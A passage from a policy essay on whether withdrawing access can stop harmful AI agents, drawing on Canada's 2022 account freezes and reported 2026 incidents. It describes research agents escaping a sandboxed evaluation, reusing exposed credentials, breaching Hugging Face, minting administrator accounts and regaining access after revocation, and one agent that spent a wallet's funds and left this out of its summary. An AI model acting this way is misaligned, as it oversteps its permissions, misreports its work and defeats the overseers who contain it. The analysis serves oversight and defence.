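In the earlier example, at £720 an hour, each account brings in £2,640 before the bank closes it. If a replacement costs £100, the gang will keep buying replacements until the bank reduces the delay to about eight minutes. If the bank reduces it to 30 minutes, each account brings in £360, and a replacement cost of £400 makes the business unprofitable. Moderate improvements in both can therefore make the business unprofitable when neither would alone. Unprofitability would not deter an uncontrolled agent that pursues its goal at a loss, although the agent may eventually run out of money.

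Friction answers the speed argument only if, like Denton's spending limits, it is already in place when the harm begins.

Friction is useful against the detection argument when it applies to every agent, because it then works without anyone knowing which agent is harmful. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew that firms give agents credentials that expire, so that "the agents don't operate in perpetuity". He would also route their requests through a gateway that checks for sudden spikes or unusually large downloads. But if credentials renew automatically, a harmful agent that nobody has noticed will be able to renew its own. A careful operator can require a person to approve each renewal, but this won't stop an agent whose operator is hostile and approves the renewals.

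Friction does least against an agent that can operate independently, because it works only where the agent has to deal with someone else. Vermeer suggests that shortages could matter even in his extreme scenario, because a rogue AI might have to "scrounge for resources" across scattered devices while a defensive AI could use whole data centres. Nobody has tested this possibility.

Someone has to use the time that friction gains to remove the agent. Gruetzemacher insists on this for the much larger incidents he considers, because responders who lift containment before neutralising the threat are back where they started. The reversibility that Denton values is useful with the bakery's agent once the owner has corrected the fault, but restoring the account of an agent that is still working against its victims lets the harm resume.

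## The view that emergency powers to cut people off do too much harm

Critics of emergency freezes find the reversibility that Denton values only partly reassuring, because unfreezing a bank account does not undo a rent payment missed during the freeze. Their objection predates AI agents and concerns the people affected by a cut-off.

Someone whose accounts stop working cannot collect wages, pay rent or, in some shops, buy food, and someone who loses a digital identity may be unable to sign in to the service that handles complaints. Either loss can hurt as much as a criminal fine, yet it usually comes before anyone has proved wrongdoing, and the person has to challenge it without money for a lawyer.

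Many of these people will be innocent if harmful agents are rare. Suppose banks screen 10 million agents, of which 100 are harmful, and the screening catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful agents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 in every 100 cut-offs would be mistakes.

Another objection is that a later government could misuse these powers. Governments justify them by the worst cases, such as terrorism or a rogue AI system, but the definition of who counts as a target can be widened. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that governments could drift into using crises as a standing excuse to rule by decree. It treats Canada as a notable exception, because Canadian courts ruled that the government had exceeded its powers by declaring an emergency in 2022. The government had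 used that emergency to make banks freeze protesters' accounts.

### Canada's freeze of February 2022

In late January 2022 protesters against Canada's COVID-19 rules drove hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa and blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks. Others blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before, and the next day issued an order to the financial industry.

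Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks, credit unions, insurers, payment companies, crowdfunding sites and other firms to stop dealing in the property of any "designated person" and stop providing that person with financial services. This meant anyone engaged "directly or indirectly" in activities that the accompanying regulations prohibited, such as joining an assembly likely to lead to a breach of the peace, travelling to one or supplying the people there. Firms had to check continually whether they held such a person's property and report it without delay to the federal police (the RCMP) or the security intelligence service. They needed no court order to act, and the Order protected them from civil suits for complying.

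The firms also had to work out who the designated persons were. The RCMP gave them the names of people under criminal investigation and details of vehicles in downtown Ottawa. Beyond that, it advised them to "leverage the news" and social media, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's judgment in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

Banks had begun freezing accounts by 17 February, two days after the order, as Reevely (2022) reported in *'We now have the tools to follow the money'*. Counts of the accounts differ. On 22 February Isabelle Jacques, a senior finance official, told a parliamentary committee that over 206 accounts holding about C$7.8 million had been frozen, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The appeal court later put the number at about 257, belonging to about 57 people and organisations. The public inquiry that the Act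 requires estimated about 290 accounts and C$8 million, as Gambrill (2023) quotes in *No one's auto insurance was suspended under the Emergencies Act*. One payment company's account held about C$3.8 million of the money, according to evidence published by the Parliament of Canada. The other accounts therefore held an average of about C$14,500 each, which a household or a one-truck business might need for its bills.

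Banks started to unfreeze accounts on 21 February, after police had cleared the Ottawa streets, and the government revoked the emergency two days later. The duty to freeze had lasted eight days. The order contained no rules for ending a freeze, and banks were unsure how to tell when someone was no longer a designated person. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, considered this a serious gap in a measure meant to persuade people to leave. Canada Local News' *Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest* (2023) records that he also called it "clearly unjust" to freeze the accounts of people with no connection to the protests, as had happened to some joint account holders. One MP complained that the government had made no allowance for child support payments, according to openparliament.ca (2022).

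It is hard to establish how much the freeze helped end the protests, because it coincided with a police operation. Public Safety Canada's briefing *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) claims that the measures disrupted funding and sent vehicle owners a strong message to go home. But police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest blocked crossing, the day before the emergency began, and in Ottawa they arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles between 17 and 21 February.

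### What the courts decided

Rouleau concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency. But he did not find the factual basis "overwhelming", and he accepted that reasonable people could disagree, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report*. He also held that the freezes were not a "seizure" under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, as the finance blog Moneyness (2024) explains.

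In January 2024 the Federal Court reached the opposite conclusion on both points. Justice Richard Mosley found that the declaration was unreasonable and went beyond the government's powers. He reasoned that most people would regard losing access to their bank account as a seizure, and he found the seizure unreasonable because the order set no objective standard of proof. The RCMP officer in charge had confirmed that the police needed only a bare belief that someone was a designated person. Mosley was also troubled that those affected had no way to question the decision.

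The Federal Court of Appeal upheld most of this in January 2026, but it disagreed about the freeze itself. It found that the freeze was not a seizure, because the Charter's protection against unreasonable search and seizure covers privacy, not the enjoyment of property, and blocking a person's money reveals nothing about that person. It did find the reporting duty unconstitutional, because banks had to give the police private financial records without a warrant, on a weak standard of proof and with no means of review. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the court ruled against the order's panopticon effect and left the chokepoint effect largely alone. It did not decide whether the freeze took property without due process under a separate law, the Canadian Bill of Rights, an argument that the two litigants whose accounts banks had frozen did not raise.

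The judgment still supports the argument from misuse. According to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026), the court stressed that Parliament had written the Emergencies Act in "narrowly defined terms" because of abuses under the earlier War Measures Act. Two courts have now found that the first government to use the Act went beyond what it allows. The question remains open, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals from two civil-liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal*.

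### Pressure without an order

Canada's government at least issued a written order that people could challenge in court. In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks began publishing leaked US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America stopped handling payments to it. No court had ordered them to, and the US Treasury said the following month that it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list. WikiLeaks claimed to have lost 95 per cent of its revenue, though it went on publishing. Its supporters had no official decision to appeal against, so they turned to contract law. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Valitor, a local partner of Visa, had broken its contract by cutting off the company that collected WikiLeaks' donations.

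Operation Choke Point, which the US Department of Justice began in 2013, targeted fraudulent merchants by investigating the banks and payment companies that served them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included lawful businesses such as gun sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. Lawful firms complained that banks were dropping them to avoid trouble. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over. The department's ethics office had found that its lawyers did not improperly target lawful lenders. That finding is compatible with the complaints, since a bank that fears an investigation may drop a lawful customer even if no official wants it to.

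President Trump's August 2025 order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, cites Operation Choke Point. It tells regulators to remove "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, from their guidance, and calls for decisions about accounts to be based on individual, objective assessments of risk. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a rule that would bar them from penalising banks over reputation risk. Under these principles, a bank could still cut off an agent for stealing, but regulators who hinted that banks should avoid customers who use agents would be repeating the conduct the order condemns.

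### When a person and an agent share an account

An agent that pays through its user's account is much like the second holder of a joint account. Canada's government defended freezing joint accounts by arguing that exempting them would have made the freeze easy to evade. The same reasoning would lead a bank to suspend the person along with the agent, especially if the agent uses the person's password.

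The damage can spread further when an organisation is cut off. If a hospital pharmacy's agent places false orders for medicines through the pharmacy's only login and the supplier revokes it, the pharmacist can't order insulin by hand either. Suppose a payroll company's agent pays 3,000 workers at 40 firms from one account, and some payments for one firm are fraudulent. Freezing the account on Thursday night would stop every wage due on Friday. Seizing a shared domain name can take down innocent websites.

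The order in Ottawa also covered vehicle insurance, but the RCMP didn't send its lists to insurers, because protesters without insurance would have been unable to drive home. An agent may also need some access to stop safely. If the pharmacy's agent cancels an old order and loses its login before placing the replacement, the cut-off itself causes a shortage.

South recommends giving each agent its own credentials, which would let the supplier stop the agent without blocking the pharmacist's login. Denton proposes a register of agents, which would also have spared banks from searching the news for names. But a government that wanted to misuse the power to cut agents off could use the register to find targets, such as every agent that collects donations for a protest movement.

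### Narrow, short, reviewed and compensated

The Canadian government defended its measures as "targeted, proportional, time-limited", according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). Police and banks did apply them in a targeted way. Angelina Mason of the Canadian Bankers Association told MPs that the RCMP's figures covered 180 accounts at the six largest banks, which have over 60 million customers, as openparliament.ca records. But the order itself was much broader, and the appeal court noted that it covered people who gave food or water to peaceful protesters. Police and banks kept the measures narrow by showing restraint, which other officials might not do.

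Canada's experience most strongly supports the claim that cut-offs would be short. But the protest had a clear end, which an uncontrolled agent's activity may not have, and even a two-day cut-off is too long when a payroll is due.

Review was the weakest part. The Act provides for a parliamentary committee and an inquiry, but neither could unfreeze anyone's account that week. The first court ruling came 23 months after the freeze. The appeal court suggested safeguards the government could have included, such as a reliable source of names, a higher standard of suspicion, prior authorisation and a way for people to challenge the action against them. Review within hours of a suspension suits fast-moving agents better than prior authorisation, which would make the cut-off slower.

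The government promised to pay tow-truck operators for their help, but the order had no equivalent for people whose accounts banks froze by mistake. The Emergencies Act contains a general compensation clause, but a later payment doesn't help someone who needs to buy food now. Compensation can also prevent mistakes if the bank has to pay it. Let p be the probability that a customer is a designated person, F the fine for serving one, and C the bank's loss from freezing an innocent customer. Freezing costs the bank less than serving the customer when

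p × F > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + F)

The maximum fine for breaking the order was C$5,000. Suppose an innocent customer whose account is frozen would leave, costing the bank C$500. Ignoring possible prison terms, the bank would then expect to lose less by freezing an account once it thinks there is a 9 per cent chance that the customer is a designated person. If it also had to pay a wrongly frozen customer C$4,500, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

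Canadian banks seem to have been more careful than this calculation predicts. They did freeze some accounts that were not on the police lists, but credit unions froze fewer than ten such accounts, according to openparliament.ca. Michael Hatch of the Canadian Credit Union Association called freezing an account "the nuclear option". But people were making these decisions, and about only a few hundred accounts. An automated system that screens millions of agents would apply whatever threshold its designers chose, and a bank that faces no consequences for its mistakes has little reason to set it high.

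## Do harmful agents depend on access that someone can withdraw?

Denton expects a harmful agent to lose most of its power once banks and other companies stop serving it. Skeptics expect the agent to find a way around the cutoff. The incidents of 2026 are a first test of both predictions.

If Denton is right, an agent that exceeds its bounds relies on accounts that other parties issued. When an issuer withdraws one, the harm should stop or fall sharply and stay low until the agent gets a replacement, which should take a while because it cannot easily pass an identity check. Money should matter most. If the doubters are right, the activity should soon return by another route, and incidents should end only when someone repairs the software or stops the model itself. Critics of emergency powers could accept either result, but a cut-off that doesn't work would be even harder to justify to the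 people it hits by mistake.

A cut-off that comes too late is no test of either view, because the agent may have depended on the access until it finished.

### OpenAI's first revocation

The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is the best documented of the year. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and the agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks.

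On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal server that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the software developer Simon Willison compiled from a talk by OpenAI, lists both the outage and the revocation under 4 July.

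The cut-off delay was about nine days from the administrator access. Detection and attribution took roughly one day. The other eight passed after the advice to let the run continue, so a faster way to revoke credentials would have made almost no difference.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI revoked credentials, rebuilt the server, stopped giving new agents the login that all agents had shared, and blocked the weakness it had discovered. At first this worked, and three attempts to reach outside sites on 6 July failed. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness.

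A revocation and a repair together delayed the agents by only about two days, but this supports the doubters less than it seems to, because the agents didn't overcome a shutdown. OpenAI restarted the evaluations and supplied the computers. It had also trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the server in unintended ways, and its later review found that training had rewarded some behaviour of this kind. Revoking an agent's credentials doesn't remove what the model has learned.

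### Logins that strangers had left in public

Once online, the agents found publicly visible, working credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face and other services. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others. Another exposed credential gave agents access to an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, where they stored files from 9 to 13 July.

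The agents depended on access that someone could withdraw, as Denton would predict. The services that had issued these logins, at least four by the count of Lieu's office, could have revoked them in seconds. But they didn't know they needed to, because they had little reason to suspect a user who presented a valid credential.

The number of credentials also mattered. If Hugging Face had noticed and revoked only thirteen of the fourteen, the agents would still have had one. An issuer can avoid this problem by searching public pages for its own credentials and revoking any it finds, which it can do without knowing that any agent exists. Doing this in early July would have removed all fourteen logins, although the agents might have found another way in.

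### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

The agents obtained their first credentials from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command there that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one program on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters, groups of computers that work together. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging system. From then on, Hugging Face could not shut them out by cancelling the login they had started with.

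Reports give the length of the attack as either two and a half days or four and a half. Hatagale, writing for the security company SecureLayer7, explains that the longer figure covers the whole campaign, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half days. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, according to its own analysis, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, quotes. Dividing all of these actions by two and a half days gives about 290 an hour, but that figure combines the actions of the longer period with the hours of the shorter one. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* allow a better estimate:

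| Period | Hours | Recorded actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campaign, 9 to 13 July | 108 | about 17,600 | about 163 |
| 11 July to the last action on 13 July | 62 | about 12,700 | about 204 |
| 11 July alone, the busiest day | 24 | 7,677 | about 320 |

At 204 actions an hour, the agents could take about 34 more actions in the ten minutes a responder might need to find and revoke a credential. Many of these actions would be failures or repeats, so the rate is a poor guide to how much damage each one would do.

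Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed them from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. Because it did all this within a few days, we can't tell how much the revocations alone achieved. The agents may also have finished what they were doing, since they had already copied four private code repositories and a private 731-megabyte test file.

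Revoking access could not recover those files. Hugging Face also could not ask the operator to stop the agents, because it did not know who the operator was, or whether the model behind them ran at a provider or on somebody's own machines. It had to respond as if the operator were hostile. The operator would have been willing to help but did not know that its own agents were responsible.

### The request of 20 July

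On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It still didn't suspect its own agents. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the evaluations.

On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored at Organization 1. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while dealing with its own breach. This suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and other matching evidence then supported that conclusion.

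This exchange somewhat supports Denton's side. Hugging Face had withdrawn part of the agents' access without knowing who ran them, and before the operator knew there was anything to withdraw.

But the agents were still running, and on 19 July they were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some of them, which used a different model, used material that earlier agents had left on the internal server to regain administrator access. They could then create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Revoking credentials one by one doesn't stop an agent that can do this, so responders have to replace the system that issues them.

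The renewed activity lasted 11 days and 17 hours, from the first access to the internet on 8 July until OpenAI began to stop the evaluations. It went undetected for all but about the last five and a half hours.

OpenAI then shut down much more than the agents' credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used to exchange messages. They stopped the evaluation from running, initially blocked all outbound network access for this kind of research work, and started rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of research models and locked away the models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. It found one more version still running and shut it down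 on 29 July.

The access involved, and the results of withdrawing it, compare as follows:

| What the agents used | Who could withdraw it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that OpenAI had given them | OpenAI | OpenAI revoked them on 5 July, and agents were back online on 8 July |
| Exposed logins of other people | The service that issued each login, or its owner | Agents used them for several days before anyone connected them with OpenAI |
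| Credentials taken from Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face revoked them in the week of 13 July, after the agents had copied data |
| Administrator credentials that agents created | OpenAI, by rebuilding the system that accepted them | OpenAI removed the accounts and began rebuilding on 19 and 20 July |
| The model and the computers it ran on | OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July and shut down the last known version on 29 July |

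The last row is the only one in which withdrawal stopped the agents from acting anywhere. They depended completely on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI was willing and able to cut off that access without anyone else's agreement. The doubters are right that losing accounts did not stop these agents, but the incident doesn't show that agents can survive losing all their access. It also isn't evidence about agents running on a hostile operator's own hardware.

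Even after an agent is shut down, someone has to repair the damage. California alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that this took Hugging Face's whole security team two weeks, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site.

### An attack that needed no money

OpenAI's dated list of the main events contains no payment. The agents used free public services, strangers' logins and computing power that OpenAI was already paying for. California's complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and the intrusion reached five customers' datasets. The incident counts heavily against Denton's strong claim that agents without money can do little. It doesn't count against his weak claim about friction, because the agents never reached a point where they had to pay.

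OpenAI later described an agent that did reach such a point. On 26 June, a research model updating a prototype of a crypto trading app needed a small amount of test currency to pay network fees, and it could not get any from free sources. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, it then used a funded wallet whose private key it could work out from public information, and left the spending out of its final summary. Grigera Naón (2026) points out in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the tokens had little real-world value.

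Denton could cite the first half of this episode, since a lack of money delayed the agent. The second half supports the crypto objection to his proposal, because there was no bank account to freeze. OpenAI identified the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, so a freeze that waited for its report would also have come far too late.

On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration" of banks by uncontrolled agents. Infobae notes that she did not describe what the agents had done, and that a criminal investigation need not lead to charges. If agents did get into banks' systems, the case would be direct evidence on Denton's proposal, which relies on banks being able to turn agents away.

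### What agents do when something blocks them

In several incidents, an agent went beyond its permissions after meeting an obstacle. When a government website blocked an OpenAI model's request for data on hospital beds, the model kept trying until it found a way round the block and downloaded 24 years of data, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In another case, a model changed an outside organisation's internal system and kept its access even after its changes were reversed. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI rated both incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

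The agents mostly sought outside help when they could not finish the work, according to figures from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their improvised messages to one another.

Revoking one login but leaving the agent running may put it in a similar position, with an unfinished task and one way of completing it blocked. If so, the agent could look for replacement access, as the doubters predict, and suspending its task along with its access would be safer. This is an inference, because the obstacles in these cases came from the tasks or from websites, not from someone trying to stop a harmful agent.

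The agents in the Hugging Face incident were also unusual. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and ran it without the instructions and checks that its products include. In OpenAI's later experiments, running the model with the product set-up could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. An ordinary company's agent may report an error when its token stops working.

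Other developers' models have been involved in similar incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic could stop its models at any time, so how quickly it could end the breaches again depended on how soon it noticed them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September 2026 on simulated trials of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the agent completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The trials did not measure how often cutting off an agent's access stops it.

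### Banning the accounts of a hostile operator

In all of these cases the operator wanted the agents to stop, at least once it knew. In November 2025, however, Anthropic described a hostile operator, a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, which had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Over ten days Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

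Here the model provider was the chokepoint. The group's agents needed Claude for every step, so a ban disabled them against the group's wishes. But Anthropic could ban only the accounts it had linked to the group, and the group could still switch to another model.

Hugging Face's experience suggests that such a move is realistic. When its staff first tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. It helped them reconstruct the attack, which had more than 17,000 recorded events. A hostile operator could run such a model in the same way.

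### How often agents can obtain resources by themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with computing power and found logins that other people had exposed. An uncontrolled agent that lost its host would have to obtain money, computers and accounts for itself. Evaluations measure parts of an agent's ability to do this.

In April 2025 the UK institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that cover the steps an agent would need to copy itself and keep running, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best of the five models it tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 on the hardest version of the tasks. The models could start computers at cloud providers but had difficulty with know-your-customer checks, which supports Denton's case for building on those checks.

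The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at 5 per cent for 2023 models and 60 per cent for 2025 models. The tests are simpler than the real tasks, so an agent would probably do worse outside the laboratory, but models have improved considerably since 2025.

A success rate on single tasks can mislead in both directions. Suppose an agent needs to complete four steps in a row (get money, open an account, rent a computer, install itself) and succeeds at each 60 per cent of the time. It completes all four with a probability of

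0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent. A single agent that has lost its access would therefore usually fail. If ten agents try independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

or 75 per cent. Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to be independent, since they may all fail at the same identity check. The real figure for ten agents would then be lower than 75 per cent, perhaps far lower. This is an argument for making at least one step, such as the identity check, hard in a way that more attempts don't overcome.

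### What would settle the point

The most useful figure would be the share of incidents that ended after a cut-off alone, without a repair, a rebuild or a shutdown of the model. The cut-off on 5 July in the Hugging Face incident counts as one clear failure. Hugging Face's own revocations can't be counted as successes or failures, because the company took its other measures at about the same time.

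A count based on published incidents would be biased. Successful cut-offs are probably missing, because a business that revokes a faulty agent's API key and has no further trouble has little reason to publicize it. Many failures may be missing as well. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such occasions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

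In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, under which it tracks, investigates and discloses cases of unwanted model behaviour. These disclosures could provide better records of whether withdrawing access stops harmful agents. Each report would need to state which access someone withdrew and when, whether the agent's activity resumed, how long that took, and what else responders did. The reports would also need to distinguish agents whose operators helped responders from those whose operators did not, since a high success rate in the first group would be little evidence of success in the second.

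Even a modest number of such reports would be informative. If a cut-off alone had ended 24 of 30 comparable incidents, the true success rate would probably lie between about 63 and 90 per cent. That would be enough to reject both the view that capable agents nearly always get round a cut-off and the view that cut-offs nearly always work.

Responders to real incidents rightly do everything they can at once, which hides the effect of each measure, and more incident reports won't solve this. A test network with simulated banks, mail services and cloud providers would avoid the problem. Researchers could give the same agent the same harmful task many times and withdraw only one randomly chosen kind of access in each run. They could then compare how often losing a bank account, a mailbox or the model itself stopped the harm, and how long the agent took to recover when the harm continued. Some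 runs should leave a few working logins exposed on the simulated internet, because agents found such logins on the real one.

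## Can an account be tied to the right agent in time?

In July 2026 Hugging Face revoked stolen logins without knowing who was using them, which it could do because it had issued the logins itself. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended. A bank that wants to stop one agent without cutting off its customer has to identify that agent, and a court has to know whom to order. In the invented card fraud, attribution took two hours of the 3 hours 40 minutes.

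### From an action to a person

Attribution means linking an action to a credential, the credential to an agent instance (one running copy of an agent), the instance to its operator, and the operator to a person who can be reached. Usually a different party holds the evidence for each link.

Suppose the mill receives an order at three in the morning for 400 sacks of flour, ten times what the bakery usually buys. Tying the order to a credential is easy, because the mill recorded the card number and the bank logged the payment. Other services can also record which credential was used, because they have to check it before they act on it. But if a thief has copied the card details, the log correctly identifies the card but doesn't show who used it.

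Tying the card to an instance is harder if the bakery has given the same card to three agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates several things that people mean by an agent's identity. One is the trained model, but thousands of agents may run on the same model. Another is the agent's configuration, meaning its instructions and tools, which changes whenever someone edits the instructions. The most precise is workload identity, in which an authority checks the properties of a running program and issues it a short-lived certificate. The certificate shows which process on which machine sent a request, so the mill can tell which process ordered the flour. It would look the same if hidden text on a web page had taken over the agent, so it doesn't predict what the process will do next.

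Hosting contracts and accounts with model providers tie an instance to its operator. This evidence can point to several firms, such as the bakery, the software company whose agent it rents and the company that hosts the program. There is less of this evidence when one agent starts another. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth 2.0, the token standard behind the bakery's mailbox access, works well when authority is handed over once but cannot track a chain of handovers.

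A bank's identity checks normally identify the person behind an operator, but the trading agent's company has dissolved, and the fraud gang may have opened its account in a borrowed name. An investigator can follow payments across a public blockchain without ever learning a name. Even an honest operator, such as the bakery owner, may be asleep and unreachable at three in the morning.

A responder does not need all four links before acting:

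| Someone has tied the action to | A responder can then | The likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | Revoke that card, key or token | Cutting off everyone else who uses it |
| An instance | Stop that process, or withdraw its own credential | Missing the sub-agents it has started |
| An operator | Suspend everything the operator holds, or ask it to stop the agent | Cutting off the operator's harmless agents |
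| A person who answers | Ask, question or order | Believing a hostile operator |

The bank can suspend the card at 03:05 based on the first row alone. It needs the later rows to decide whether to restore the card and to recognise a fraud gang that returns with a new account.

### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Most organisations have not given their agents the means to establish the second link. A review by Otsuka and colleagues cites a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having an identity of their own, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. Others run them on logins that belong to people. The review gives no figure for this last group, and the categories may overlap, so the survey is only a rough sign that agents with their own identity are a minority.

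The paper also cites an analysis of 27 million machine identities, such as keys and service accounts, in which they outnumbered human identities 144 to 1. An administrator trying to find out which program uses a key may therefore have a very long list to search.

In an invented example, a housing association runs twelve agents that book repairs with a heating contractor, all using the same API key and server. On a freezing Monday, one agent misreads a rule and starts cancelling six boiler repairs an hour, while the other eleven together book 88 repairs an hour. The contractor's log shows the same key and address for all twelve, so neither identifies the agent that is cancelling repairs.

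If the association takes two hours to find the faulty agent, 12 households lose their appointments if the key stays active, while revoking it blocks 176 new bookings, so the contractor would do better to wait. If the faulty agent were instead sending strangers the entry codes to people's homes, the contractor should revoke the key at once and accept the blocked bookings. Because the agents share a key, the contractor can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. It could refuse all cancellations for the morning, but this approach works only when the other agents don't need to take the harmful action. If each of the twelve agents had its own key, the contractor could revoke one within minutes and lose about eight bookings an hour.

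Some banks are now making this change for the agents they run themselves. ČT24's *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních*, which summarises a Reuters report, describes banks that give agents specific logins and permissions, much as they do with employees, and are looking for ways to notice when an agent starts using an employee's login. According to Ziua News' *Giganții bancari din SUA sunt în stare de alertă* (2026), they are also checking how to identify what an agent did before someone stopped it. A bank can order these measures for its own agents but not for its customers' agents.

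### How an agent can identify itself

Web Bot Auth is a proposal under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It lets a website check which service sent an automated request:

1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on its own web domain.
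3. When the agent contacts a website, it signs the request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the website and carries a time of creation and an expiry time, and the request shows where to find the public key.
4. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and the times, and decides whether it trusts that domain.

A valid signature proves that someone who controls the domain's key recently signed this request for this website. The agent can include a single-use number so that a thief who copies the request cannot send it again.

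The key normally belongs to the agent service, not to each customer's agent. If a thousand bakeries rent agents from one company, the mill sees the same signature on all their orders. It still can't tell whose agent placed an order unless the service says which customer it is acting for, or can find out quickly when the mill asks.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same kind of signature to shopping. Visa approves an agent service and lists its public key in a directory. The agent signs each request for a particular shop and marks whether it is browsing or paying, and the shop checks the signature against the key in the directory. In the same exchange, the agent can send payment details and information that helps the shop recognise the customer. The protocol therefore covers more of the chain than Web Bot Auth does, but only among participating shops and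 agent services.

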